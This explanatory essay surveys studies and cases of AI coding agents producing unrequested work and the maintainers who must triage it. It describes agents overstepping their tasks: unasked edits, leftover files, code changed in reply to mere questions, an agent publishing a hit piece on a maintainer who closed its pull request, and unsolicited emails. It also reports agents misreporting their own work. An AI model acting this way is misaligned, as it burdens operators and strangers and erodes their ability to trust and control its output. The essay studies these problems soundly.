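# The human work of reviewing, rejecting and cleaning up what AI agents produce unasked

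## What an unrequested artifact is and who has to deal with it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to edit files, run commands or send messages. Most of the documented cases concern coding agents. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes these as tools that take a goal in ordinary language, break it down into tasks and write or run code with little human intervention. The operator is the person or team that starts an agent and is responsible for what it does. An artifact is anything the agent leaves behind that someone else can come across, whether a file, a code change, a report, a ticket, a message or a process that is still running.

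An artifact is unrequested if neither the operator's instruction nor an invitation from the recipient called for it. Someone then has to find it, work out what it is, keep or refuse it, and undo its effects. Most of the evidence on this work comes from software projects, because many of them keep a public record of each proposed change and its outcome.

### One small change and what arrived with it

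Balić (2026), in *Eager Agents*, describes a job that grew beyond what he asked for. He wanted his agent to add support for one outside service, Steel, to agent-browser, a Vercel project that already supported three others. He had set the agent to save and publish its work without asking him. When he came back, it had changed ten files and added 454 lines. The agent had added the integration, and the code was good, but it had also added tests, documentation, command-line help text, a changelog entry, improvements to nearby code and some helper functions (small reusable pieces of code).

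The integration stayed, but Balić then made five rounds of corrections by hand, removing files the agent should not have added, simplifying documentation it had overwritten and tidying code that worked but was too wordy. The tests and documentation were not bad in themselves. For the three earlier integrations, though, the project's own people had written them later, bit by bit, and Balić thought having everything at once was "sort of" better.

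His list leaves out the summary document, which is a common item. In a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Why Does Claude in Cursor Keep Creating Markdown “Work Summary” Files?*, a user complains that Claude models create files such as SUMMARY.md and REPORT.md to describe what they have just done, sometimes several after a very small change. The user would rather have a few lines in the chat. Deleting such a file takes a moment if the operator notices it before it goes into the project with everything else.

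Edits to nearby code are harder to dispose of, and a made-up example in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) shows why. A function that reads dates crashes on empty text when it should return nothing. A human developer fixes this in two lines. The agent's version contains the fix plus an input type check, a line of debug logging and a renamed variable. The agent also wrote a script to reproduce the crash but deleted it, so nobody else has to. The task's test fails if the fix is removed, but still passes if any of the other three edits is removed.

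The operator cannot safely keep the fix and delete the rest unread, because tests do not cover everything that people want from a program. For that reason, and because the same procedure also marks a good deal of human developers' code as unneeded, Goel and colleagues treat its result as an upper bound on the true excess. Most of the surplus code in their data also changed how the program behaves, so the operator has to read the extra check and decide whether the new behaviour is welcome. The new variable name should change nothing, but someone has to confirm that too. There is more reason to keep an added test file, because the agents' own tests caught most of the artificial bugs that Goel and colleagues planted in the code.

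Recent agents still often leave surplus files. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports unrequested test and draft scripts in up to 79% of runs on tasks that involve operating a computer system, but in no more than about 10% of runs on coding tasks.

### How a change gets into a project

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which is in effect a folder containing all the project's files and their histories. GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, calls each saved change to one or more files a commit. Balić's five rounds of corrections were five commits. A branch is a parallel version of the repository where people can work without changing the main version.

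Someone who wants to move changes from a branch into the main version opens a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes it as a place to discuss and review work before it becomes part of the project. Reviewers look at the diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes, and can ask for alterations. They accept the request by merging it, which adds the changes to the main version, or refuse it by closing it, which leaves the main version as it was.

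A project's maintainers have the authority to merge or close submissions. In open-source software, which anyone may use, modify and share, they are often volunteers. They begin with triage, sorting submissions into those to review, put off or reject. This practice is older than AI agents. According to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, the Mozilla and GNOME projects built formal triage systems because most incoming bug reports needed filtering before anyone spent serious time on them.

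A pull request is a kind of gate, a point where work stops until a person or a rule lets it continue. Balić had removed the gate on his own side when he let the agent publish unattended, but the one on Vercel's side remained.

### Whose agent it was

In the simpler situation, the operator's own agent exceeds its task and the operator has to deal with the result. An overeager action is a step the operator did not authorise, taken in pursuit of his goal. A mild example is writing a changelog entry for a job that needed none. The operator knows what he asked for, can word the next instruction differently, and can throw the whole result away without having to explain why to anyone.

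In the other situation, someone else's agent sends work to a person who never asked for it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun sent the project a pull request with a small speed improvement. As the programmer Willison (2026) noted, the change addressed a task that matplotlib had publicly labeled "Good first issue", a label projects use to attract new contributors. But matplotlib also requires that a human be able to show they understand any new code, so the project was not inviting unattended agents to do the task.

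Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that closing that request was routine. The agent then searched for information about him and published a blog post attacking his character and motives. Shambaugh now had a second, worse unrequested artifact to deal with. He did not know whose agent it was, so he could only ask the operator publicly to get in touch.

Agents also produce unrequested artifacts other than code, such as emails. The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, an experiment in which agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue an open-ended goal. On Christmas Day 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed from the project's logs how one agent found the email address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, in the public record of a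 code change and sent him a long letter of thanks. Pike was furious. The goal hadn't mentioned him or email, and he had no connection with the experiment.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the email had probably wasted very little time, but that his team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. He is likely right about the time for one email. But as more operators make the same estimate, it understates the total more, because each counts only his own agent's messages and the recipient gets them all. Willison expected agents to make mistakes, and he objected to letting them write to strangers with no human review rather than to the time lost.

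Balić's case belongs partly to both situations. His agent had already opened the pull request on Vercel's project by the time he looked, so whatever he did not clean up was left for Vercel's maintainers to judge. They had less information than he did, because a recipient seldom sees the instruction an agent was given. Even when a stranger explicitly tells his agent to produce something, the recipient has not asked for it.

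### Unrequested and wrong are different faults

Whether anyone asked for a piece of work is separate from whether it is correct. Balić had not wanted the documentation, but it was accurate enough to keep in simplified form. An agent can also do exactly the job it was given and do it badly.

Deciding what a request covers can be hard, because no instruction lists everything it implies. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses a workable rule for code, counting changes outside the functions named in the task as extra unless those functions need them. Improving an unrelated function would therefore be extra, while adding a helper that the new code calls would be part of the job. The rule has no counterpart for tests, summaries or emails, where much depends on what the operator expected. Balić points out that a ten-file pull request is fine for someone who expected ten files.

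The agent's settings also matter. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, advises users who want "above and beyond" work to ask for it explicitly. It also offers two opposite standing instructions that an operator can give the model. One tells the model to make changes by default and infer what the user most likely wants, and the other tells it to leave files alone until the user clearly asks for an edit. A question such as "could this function be better?" may count as a request for edits under the first instruction but only as a request for advice under the second. Some disputes over unrequested work probably come from a default that the operator never checked.

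Tests check only whether code works, so they cannot establish whether the user asked for it. In *The tests passed the patch still guessed*, a small experiment on the forum LessWrong, coding agents received a feature request that left one boundary of the work undefined. The experiment's rules called for the agent to ask the user. In four of nine runs the agent changed the code without asking, and all four versions passed every test. This shows that code can pass every test even when it depends on a decision that nobody had given the agent to make. It does not show that agents should always ask, because the experiment adopted ask-first as its policy only for this case.

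Maintainers also distinguish faulty work from unwanted work when they reject pull requests. For *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) read several hundred rejected requests from agents and sorted the reasons. They put incorrect code, incomplete code and failed tests under one heading, and duplicates and unwanted features under another. One maintainer called an agent's changes to a test file "entirely wrong". Another did not know what the request was, and wrote that it did not look like something that belonged in the repository. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) also has a category for requests that do not fit a project's direction and do not merit its limited resources, regardless of code quality.

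Rejection is weak evidence that the work was faulty. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests and found an observable failure by the agent in only 36% of them. Another third had no recorded reason for the rejection, and some of those may well have been faulty too. The popular term "AI slop", for low-value generated content, further blurs the distinction between faulty and unwanted work, because people apply it both to bad work and to decent work they did not want.

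### Copies that compete with the accepted version

An artifact is noncanonical if it sits beside the accepted version of the work without being part of it. Every open pull request is noncanonical but harmless, because everyone can see that it is a proposal. Noncanonical artifacts cause problems when a reader cannot tell which version is the accepted one. An agent might leave its own project plan next to the team's, leave a spare copy of a settings file next to the real one, or write a second function for reading dates in a project that already had one. Even when these are correct, the next person to open the folder has to find out which version to follow, and may fix a bug in one copy while the program keeps using the other.

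Duplicate pull requests raise the same problem for a whole proposal. Ehsani and colleagues cite a maintainer who closed an agent's pull request because another one had already gathered all the changes to that part of the code. The rejected version may have worked well, but a project doesn't need two versions of the same change.

Outdated text can also conflict with the code. Many repositories contain a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions for agents. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains how these instructions become outdated. A line like "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as a command, but it records how the code looked when someone wrote it, and it stays the same when the code later changes. The agent software gives the file to the model as instructions to obey, but the model sees the code only when the agent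 opens it, so the agent follows the outdated line. The finding does not apply directly to stray summaries or plans, which lack the privileged place of instruction files. Still, a later agent that finds an old plan may mistake it for the current one.

### Classifying, rejecting and cleaning up

To classify an artifact, someone has to read enough of it to know what it is, whether anyone asked for it and what already depends on it. How long this takes depends on the artifact's reviewability, meaning how far it comes with the context, evidence, limits and answerable author that a reviewer needs. Matplotlib requires such an author with its rule that a human must understand the change. GitHub attributes the strain on maintainers mainly to this work, because a pull request now takes seconds to generate but no less effort to review than before.

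Rejecting an unrequested artifact takes judgement, and it uses up some goodwill if someone else submitted it. An operator who discards his own agent's summary file doesn't have to explain why. A maintainer who closes a stranger's request usually gives a reason, may have to defend it, and risks turning away a newcomer who meant well.

An artifact takes more work to clean up the further it has travelled. A file that never left the operator's computer only needs deleting. Once a pull request has been merged into the main version, GitHub's revert function opens a new pull request to undo it, which someone also has to handle. Nobody can take back a message once its recipient has read it. Willison (2026) discussed an agent that was running a business and made mistakes in its orders. To cancel or change them, it often sent its suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY", each an unexpected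 message that they had to read and act on.

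## Why an agent given a task produces more than was asked

Agents exceed their tasks for several reasons, some better supported by evidence than others. Researchers have measured how often agents edit files in reply to a question and how often they leave working files behind, but the effect of training on long tasks is still conjecture.

### How often developers object to it

The broadest evidence comes from developers' chat logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories, from September 2024 to April 2026. About 12,200 took place in a code editor and 8,300 in a terminal, where the developer types commands.

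GPT-5.4 read each log and picked out episodes where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass with the same model removed nearly half of these because the log did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged about 93% to be genuine. The researchers sorted the episodes into seven forms, and an episode could fall under more than one.

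| Form of the problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Breaking a limit the developer had stated | 38.3% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misunderstanding the project | 11.6% |
| Going beyond the stated scope | 10.2% |
| Botching a command or tool call | 2.9% |

Agents went beyond the stated scope in about 1,640 episodes, or one for every 12 or 13 sessions. These episodes made up a larger share of the problems in editors (11.5%) than in terminals (7.8%).

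This probably understates how often agents do extra work. If a developer deleted an unwanted summary file without comment, or never noticed an extra edit, the log contains no objection and the extra work isn't counted. Some extra work is also counted under other categories. One developer asked for a minimal database change to let a single column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow, which Tang and colleagues give as an example of breaking a stated limit.

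Agents rarely fixed a problem without a developer pushing them to. Across all seven forms, only 9.3% of episodes ended in a visible resolution, and in 91.5% of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. In the remaining episodes, the developer may have fixed the problem by hand, lived with it or given up, because the logs don't record anything done outside the chat. In about 90% of all episodes, the developer lost effort and trust, but the system was not irreversibly damaged.

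### The instruction leaves the boundary open

The simplest explanation is that the developer never said where the job ended. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 11,579 editor sessions, which found that developers rarely specify a task in full at the start and instead refine it turn by turn, often after seeing what the agent has produced. So when the agent starts, the developer may not have fully decided what the task includes.

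The researchers attributed 44% of the episodes where an agent misread what the developer wanted to an instruction that left out an important detail. One developer asked for pagination, which means showing a long list in portions. The agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls, but the developer wanted separate pages to click through. Although the agent's interpretation was reasonable, the developer still had to reject the work.

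These labels are weaker evidence than the counts of what went wrong. GPT-5.4 assigned them from the chat log alone, and it matched the experts' agreed answer on the cause in 72% of a sample of 100. The two experts had agreed with each other on only 65% before they reconciled their answers. Even when a log shows that an instruction was vague, it can't show that a clearer one would have prevented the extra work.

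Clearer instructions would probably not be enough. The most common problem in the study was an agent breaking a limit that the developer had stated, and 74% of those episodes were labeled as failures to follow instructions. Some developers had to repeat instructions to reuse an existing to-do list, or to mark tasks as done only after the developer approved. Unstated limits therefore explain only part of the excess, though probably a large part.

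### A different idea of when the work is finished

Two people can agree on what a task is and still disagree about when it is complete. Balić thinks this is why his agent's ten-file change needed so much correcting. He wanted the agent to make the integration work and stop, but the agent worked to a different definition of "complete".

The agent may not have known that the project's maintainers had been adding tests and documentation later. A mature project has code, tests and documentation side by side, so a newcomer could easily conclude that a complete contribution includes all three. The project's history shows the order in which people added them, but an agent can do the job without reading it. This explanation is a guess about one case, as is Balić's view that language models are eager by nature. His account describes the problem as an operator sees it and doesn't establish how common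 it is.

Tang and colleagues found a related pattern on a larger scale, in episodes where the agent's default behaviour was sensible in general but conflicted with what the developer had explicitly asked for. For example, some developers wanted a script with as little code as possible, but the agent added checks for unusual input even though the data had already passed validation. Those checks would be good practice in many projects, but here they were extra lines for someone to read and remove. This cause accounts for only about 5% of the episodes where an agent broke a stated limit. That figure doesn't cover cases where the developer stated no preference, in which the same default would look like thoroughness and might never draw a complaint.

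Neither source tests how an agent acquires its idea of when a task is finished. Anthropic's two opposite standing instructions for Claude show that this idea is partly adjustable.

### A question taken as an order

A developer who asks why a program is slow may want it made faster or may only want an explanation. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested what models do when asked such questions without being asked for a change.

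The method starts from the log of a real coding session, cut off partway through. A second model, the auditor, then writes the developer's next messages, and the model under test responds as the agent, for at most three exchanges. A judge, also a language model, reads the whole log but scores only what happened after the cut. The method uses a real session because capable models often recognise an invented scenario as a test and may behave differently as a result. In the 300 runs of this scenario, no model voiced suspicion that it was being tested.

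Lim and Neo used the same 100 sessions, from 41 repositories, for all three models. In their "only questions" scenario, the auditor asks things like "how do we deploy this?" or "why is this slow?" and never requests a change. The agent had a standing instruction to make the smallest change that correctly did what the user had asked.

The judge applied fairly lenient rules, counting a run only if the agent changed something that no instruction still in effect covered. The agent could read files, search the project and run tests to find a good answer. It could also continue work the developer had ordered earlier in the session, because asking a question partway through a job does not cancel it.

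Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one run, the simulated developer asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen to continue silently after a failure instead of stopping, and whether a certain step would create a duplicate task. The model agreed with both criticisms, edited three files and added a change that had not come up. In another run, DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked how feasible something would be and built it in response.

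Kimi K3's written reasoning in a third run gives some idea of how this happens. The developer had asked whether there was a better way to keep two kinds of build separate. The model wrote that this was a question but "might be inviting a solution", and that the developer probably wanted an explanation and possibly an implementation. After a long stretch of design work, it edited the file. The question was ambiguous, since people do phrase requests as questions. But the two possible mistakes make different amounts of work for the developer. Someone who wanted the change and got only an explanation has to send one more message, while someone who wanted an explanation and got an edit has to read the changes and decide whether to undo them.

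A human annotator read ten of these runs without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments in the code, a Markdown text file or a background document. The judge counted these edits as real changes because its rules covered any file, but the annotator did not. After adjustment for how Lim and Neo picked the ten runs, only about 55% of the cases the judge flagged would count as real changes by the annotator's standard.

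Lim and Neo kept the strict rule, which is the better one when the concern is reviewing and cleaning up, because somebody also has to read an unrequested edit to a document, and a wrong comment can mislead the next person who works on the code. The 6 to 31 is too high as a measure of how often a question led to a change in the program itself, perhaps by nearly half, but ten runs are too few to say by how much.

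There are other reasons not to apply these rates directly to everyday use. The auditor made up the results of the agent's commands, so the agent was editing a simulated project. In all 100 original sessions, an agent had written all of the code, and a long history of requests followed by edits might make another edit more likely. The earlier turns came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so each tested model was continuing work that a different model had begun. The judge also belongs to the same family as one of the three tested models. The experiment is still solid evidence that some current models make edits when asked a question, and that they differ greatly in how often they do so.

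### Working files that nobody removes

Programmers often check that a function works by writing a short script that calls it, then delete the script after looking at the result. Agents also write such scripts, but they leave many of them in the project.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* measures this along with ten other kinds of boundary-crossing. It is a benchmark of about 7,400 automatically scored tasks built from 115 real repositories. In each task, the agent has to write a missing function; delete, add to or reorganise files; or run or test an existing function. Four of the eleven measures cover damage to the code, such as broken syntax or changes outside the target. Another four cover files that the agent created, read, altered or deleted without reason, or failed to read when it should have. Two cover needless changes to the computer's setup and excessive use of its resources, and the last records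 whether the agent failed the task.

To check for unrequested files, the benchmark compares the project after the run with the original and flags the run if it finds a new file that the task did not call for. It ignores files that the agent deleted before finishing and caches that programs create automatically. This check relies on comparing files, whereas four of the other measures rely on a language model's opinion.

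Each agent attempted a sample of 1,000 tasks. The table shows the percentage of runs that left an unrequested file. The last column shows the percentage of run-or-test tasks that a judge model considered failed. Each row pairs a model with the software that connects it to files and commands.

| Software and model | Writing code | Managing files | Running or testing | Failed to run or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
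| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 79.0 | 0.5 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 21.0 | 31.5 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 | 2.0 | 14.5 | 50.0 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 10.3 | 6.5 | 78.0 | 31.5 |
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 41.0 | 11.5 |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | 5.5 | 14.5 | 45.5 |
| smolagents, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 66.0 |
| Agno, GPT-5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 98.0 |
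| Agno, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 97.5 |
| Agno, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.8 | 4.0 | 37.0 | 83.5 |

All four models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer agents. Claude Code left files behind most often on the run-or-test tasks and almost never failed one, so leaving files behind is not a sign of a poor agent. The low figures for Agno with GPT-5 and Gemini mean little, because those agents failed nearly all of these tasks and so did less work that could leave files behind.

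The 79% needs a closer look because half of the run-or-test tasks require testing a function. For those tasks, the benchmark allows the agent to build a test harness, a small program that calls the function with sample inputs. In one of the paper's examples, an agent created, ran and deleted a permitted test file, test_elb.py. The benchmark flagged the run only because the agent had also altered two of the project's existing files.

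The paper does not specify how it scores a harness that the agent leaves in place. By the general rule it should count as an unrequested file, and the detailed results suggest that it did. GPT-5 in smolagents left files in 81% of the testing runs but in only 1% of the runs where it just had to execute a function. Some developers who ask for a test would be glad to keep the file, so part of what the benchmark counts as excess may be welcome. The execution tasks are less ambiguous because they ask the agent only to run the function and report the result, but Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands still left a file behind in 82% of those runs. The paper gives no such breakdown for Claude Code, so it is unclear how much of its 79% consists of tests that a developer might want.

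The code-writing tasks required only a function. In one example, Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands completed the function, then wrote a test file and ran it. Checking the work was sensible, but leaving the test file behind went beyond the request.

Telling the agent to tidy up did not help in the one direct test. The researchers added twelve rules to the instructions, including rules to create files only when necessary and to remove temporary files before declaring a task complete. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of runs that left files rose from 6.7% to 7.6% in smolagents and from 6.4% to 7.2% in OpenHands. The increases are too small to mean much, but there was clearly no improvement, so a missing instruction did not cause the leftover files, at least for this model. It is fairly small, and a newer model might follow the same rules better.

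### Tools that reach further than the task

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* offers some evidence that overly broad tools contribute to unrequested work. OpenHands gives the agent a file editor that can both read and write, even when the task only requires reading. With that editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash altered existing files without being asked in 30% of the run-or-test tasks, compared with 11% in smolagents. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the difference to the editor. However, the two programs also differ in other ways, including their standard instructions to the model, so the comparison alone does not prove that the editor is the cause.

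The code-writing tasks supplied a docstring, the short description at the top of a function, and asked only for the code beneath it, yet GPT-5 in OpenHands changed the docstring in 59% of runs. An agent that writes out the whole function again can easily reword the description along the way. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash in smolagents narrower tools, including one that replaces the code and keeps the docstring, the rate fell from 14% to zero. These tools later became part of CODE-KIT, the paper's proposed remedy. In this case the model did not need to understand the request better, because the tool made it much harder to change the docstring by accident.

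How much an agent leaves behind seems to depend on the particular pairing of model and software, not only on its tools, so a rate for a model on its own would be misleading. In run-or-test tasks, Qwen3-Coder left files 5.5% of the time in smolagents and 78% in OpenHands. Because smolagents runs snippets of code directly, an agent has less need to save a script first. That could explain Qwen3-Coder's lower rate there, but not why GPT-5 left files more often in smolagents (41%) than in OpenHands (21%).

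The agents also made needless changes to their working environment. Gemini 2.5 Flash in OpenHands, asked to complete a single function, did so, then installed a software package, edited a test file and added several entries to the project's history. The benchmark's judge model flagged this agent for such changes in 53% of the run-or-test tasks. That figure is less certain than the file counts because it relies on the model's judgment. The judge agreed with human annotators 92.5% of the time on this measure, but violations were so rare in the sample that a judge that never reported any would also have scored well.

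### Training on long tasks

The last explanation is how developers train the models. Lim and Neo report that Moonshot, in its description of Kimi K3, acknowledges "excessive proactiveness" and speculates that training on long tasks causes it. According to Moonshot, the model sometimes makes unexpected decisions when it runs into a minor problem or when the user's intention is ambiguous.

Training could plausibly teach a model to do more than was asked. Some training rewards a model according to an automatic check, such as whether its code passes a set of tests. On a long task of this kind there may be no user to ask, so a model that stops at every uncertainty finishes less often and earns less reward than one that picks an interpretation and continues. Unnecessary edits need not lower its reward either, since code that contains them can still pass the tests. A model trained this way could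 carry the habit into sessions where a user is present and would have preferred to be asked.

In the "only questions" result, Kimi K3 edited files about twice as often as the next model. This fits Moonshot's explanation, but it fits others equally well, because the three models come from different companies and differ in much besides the length of their training tasks. Lim and Neo did not set out to test what causes the behaviour. A proper test would compare one model before and after the long-task training, on the same sessions. Until someone publishes that comparison, Moonshot's explanation is an informed guess by the people who know the training best.

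## Unsolicited contributions from outside, and why they are rejected

Open-source maintainers now receive a lot of AI-generated work they never asked for. They reject much of it, sometimes because it is faulty and sometimes because the project has no use for it.

### Why people send more of it

Contributing to a stranger's project used to take effort, because the contributor first had to understand the code. The analyst firm RedMonk argues that this effort kept out most people who weren't serious, and that AI has removed the need for it. Danjou, who has spent over twenty years in open source, reckons in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* that a person could send perhaps five careless pull requests a day, while an agent could send five hundred. He admits that plenty of requests were poor before AI too, but there were few enough for maintainers to cope.

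The sender can still gain as much as before. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, notes that GitHub shows contributors' pictures on a project's page and charts each user's daily activity, and that recruiters take notice. Someone can now ask Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them and open pull requests, without ever having used the software. Security reports bring a similar reward, because the public notice of a flaw (a CVE) traditionally credits whoever reported it.

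Neil is guessing at other people's motives and calls his guess cynical, but many maintainers share it. For *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) read 12 blog posts, 24 Reddit threads and 13 discussions on a mailing list for open-source mentors. They found 19 passages in which people blamed incentives such as CVs, activity charts and bounties, which are payments for reporting security flaws. One person suspected that some contributors were building realistic profiles to attack widely used software later. These are maintainers' beliefs about strangers, who might explain their motives differently.

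There is somewhat better evidence that money motivates some contributors. The project behind the data-transfer tool curl stopped paying for security reports in early 2026, and its lead developer said in April that junk reports were no longer a problem, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Better AI tools may also have helped. Other people want to see what an agent can do. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that sent matplotlib a pull request, later told Shambaugh that it had been "a kind of social experiment".

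### How far the volume rose

To see whether the complaints matched what was happening in projects, Afroz and colleagues collected about 1.2 million pull requests from 294 popular repositories, from 2023 to 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly pattern of the first two years and projected it into 2025, the year in which complaints had piled up in all three of their sources. They then compared the projection with what happened.

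| Contributors | Extra pull requests per week | Volume against projection | Share merged against projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 520 | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| Returning | 497 | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| One-time | 25 | +5.8% | −18.2% |

One-time contributors are people who sent a repository exactly one pull request or issue. An issue is a public entry that describes a bug or a requested change.

The rise is smaller than the word "flood" suggests, and almost all of it comes from returning contributors. It is also uneven across repositories. Kibana, an Elastic product, averaged 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. That increase is about a third the size of the excess for all 294 repositories together, and some of it may come from Elastic employees rather than outsiders.

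The change is more striking for one-time contributors. Judging by the figures, projects would normally have merged about half of their requests, but in 2025 merged about two in five. More bad requests would explain this, but so would maintainers becoming warier of contributors they didn't know. Afroz and colleagues did not identify which requests involved AI, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also had no comparison group, so the result includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025.

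One check supports the timing. Rerunning the analysis as though the change had come in January 2024 showed no effect on the overall volume of pull requests or the share merged. This check was not run separately on one-time contributors. It also showed false effects for issues, so the findings on issues deserve little weight.

The exact sizes also need some caution. The share merged fell less overall than in either group, which is odd because the two groups together include everyone and their proportions barely changed. This may be because a separate model produced each row.

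### What maintainers labelled as slop

A more direct approach is to study only the pull requests that maintainers themselves have called slop, which some do by renaming the request or adding a label. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched pull request titles and labels in 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for terms such as "slop" and "ai spam". One of them read the 1,959 matches and removed 173, including some where "slop" meant something else. This left 1,786 pull requests in 76 repositories.

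The earliest request dates from July 2024, and for more than a year there were only a few each month. The monthly count rose to 13 in September 2025, 50 in October and 62 in January 2026. It peaked at 342 in May, followed by 327 in June and 335 in July, when the data end. The requests came from 1,074 accounts. At least half of the accounts sent only one request and the busiest sent 52, so a handful of spammers can't explain the total.

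Of the 1,786 requests, 97.9% were closed without being merged. Maintainers merged 11, and 27 were still open. Half of the requests closed without merging had waited no more than about six hours, though the maintainer may have spent only a minute on each. Maintainers closed 90% of the closed requests by hand, bots closed 5.9%, and the authors withdrew the other 4.1%.

The method almost guarantees a low merge rate, since a maintainer is unlikely to accept something they have called slop, so the rate doesn't show how AI-assisted contributions fare in general. The size of the requests is more informative. A typical flagged request had one commit and changed two files, the same as a typical request in a sample of nearly 167,000 from before AI coding tools, so maintainers could not have identified most of the flagged requests by size.

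Two thirds of the flagged requests linked to an issue, so their senders at least claimed to address a problem someone had reported. Senders disclosed the use of AI at the start in only 13.9% of the requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked.

### The reasons for refusing

Raskin and colleagues read the comments on each request and sorted the reasons that maintainers stated. A request could have more than one reason. The table gives the number of requests for each reason, with the paper's categories in plainer words.

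| Category | Reasons and number of requests |
|---|---|
| Fails a basic check | Too little evidence of testing (67), does not build (42), carries an AI's signature (7) |
| Bad code | Does not fix the problem (64), possibly malicious (3) |
| Already done | Duplicates an open request (76), problem already fixed (18), replaced by another request (12) |
| Out of touch with the project | Pointless (92), speculative (46), takes over someone else's issue (15), trivial (5) |
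| Unreasonable changes | Makes no sense (122), inconsistent (49), too large or too small (37), poor quality (36) |
| Breaks the rules | AI policy (141), contribution guidelines (88), misuse of the project (13) |
| The contributor | Suspicious profile (82), never replied (20) |
| Personal judgement | "Looks AI" (117), objects to AI on principle (9) |
| No reason given | 439 |

Bots gave a narrower range of reasons, mainly breaches of the contribution guidelines (79) and a suspicion that the request was AI-generated (54).

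Maintainers said only 106 times that a change failed to build or didn't fix the problem. Another 207 times, they found the change inconsistent, poor or senseless. The reasons under "already done" and "out of touch with the project" add up to 264, and they can all apply to code that has no faults. These figures count reasons rather than requests, so some requests appear more than once. Even so, maintainers often rejected changes because nobody needed them, and better code would not have altered those decisions.

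Two other common answers concerned the sender and the look of the work. A new account that opens several requests in a short time gives a maintainer some reason to be suspicious. "Looks AI" is harder to defend, because a beginner's clumsy work can look similar. Raskin and colleagues accept that some of the flagged requests may come from inexperienced people. They are somewhat reassured that few of the senders protested, but this is weak evidence, because a beginner who is rejected within hours may leave without protesting.

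### Work that nobody needed

Duplicates are easy to create when a project's list of issues is public, because two people can give the same issue to their agents at about the same time, and neither has to check what is already open. The maintainer then has to compare the two requests to see whether the later one adds anything. Sometimes it does, as in the 12 cases of replacement, where a new request took over some or all of the earlier one's changes. Contributors had less excuse for the 18 requests that addressed problems the project had already marked as fixed.

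Even a public issue may not be open to everyone. In 15 cases the sender had taken up an issue that belonged to another contributor or that the project was still debating. Projects also keep their simplest tasks for newcomers, and one mentor in the study by Afroz and colleagues complained that contributors were "monopolizing" them.

Speculative changes probably take more effort to reject. Some of the 46 tried to fix a fault that can't occur in practice, often because a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns had raised a false alarm. Others "corrected" behaviour that the developers had intended, or added features nobody had discussed. A maintainer can't confidently reject a fix for an imaginary bug without working out why the bug can't occur, which may take longer than checking a fix for a real one.

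Pointless changes were the largest of these groups, at 92. They included edits to code that the project is phasing out and formatting-only changes. The five trivial requests made improvements, such as correcting a typo, that were too small for the maintainers to want.

Neil describes receiving three pull requests from an account with almost no activity since 2018. They corrected spelling and grammar in his project's code comments. Claude had made the corrections, which were right and harmless. Neil wondered why someone had chosen these when the code had so many known problems marked in it. He concluded that the requests weren't about his project, and he closed all three without comment.

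He concedes that this may have been unreasonable, since a corrected typo is an improvement and takes moments to merge. But he doesn't want to set a precedent that people can earn a place on the contributor list by asking a robot to fix typos. That argument is strong for a project with a long queue, but weaker for one that gets a few requests a month.

Maintainers also used to get more than code from small contributions. One mentor in Afroz and colleagues' study had enjoyed reviewing people's flawed first attempts because the mistakes came from a genuine effort to learn, but now felt that reviewing was like doing free work for robots. Another said that a patch used to show what had confused its author, and that AI hides those gaps in understanding. If the point of accepting a beginner's change was to gain a contributor, the same change from someone who won't return is worth much less.

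### How common it is

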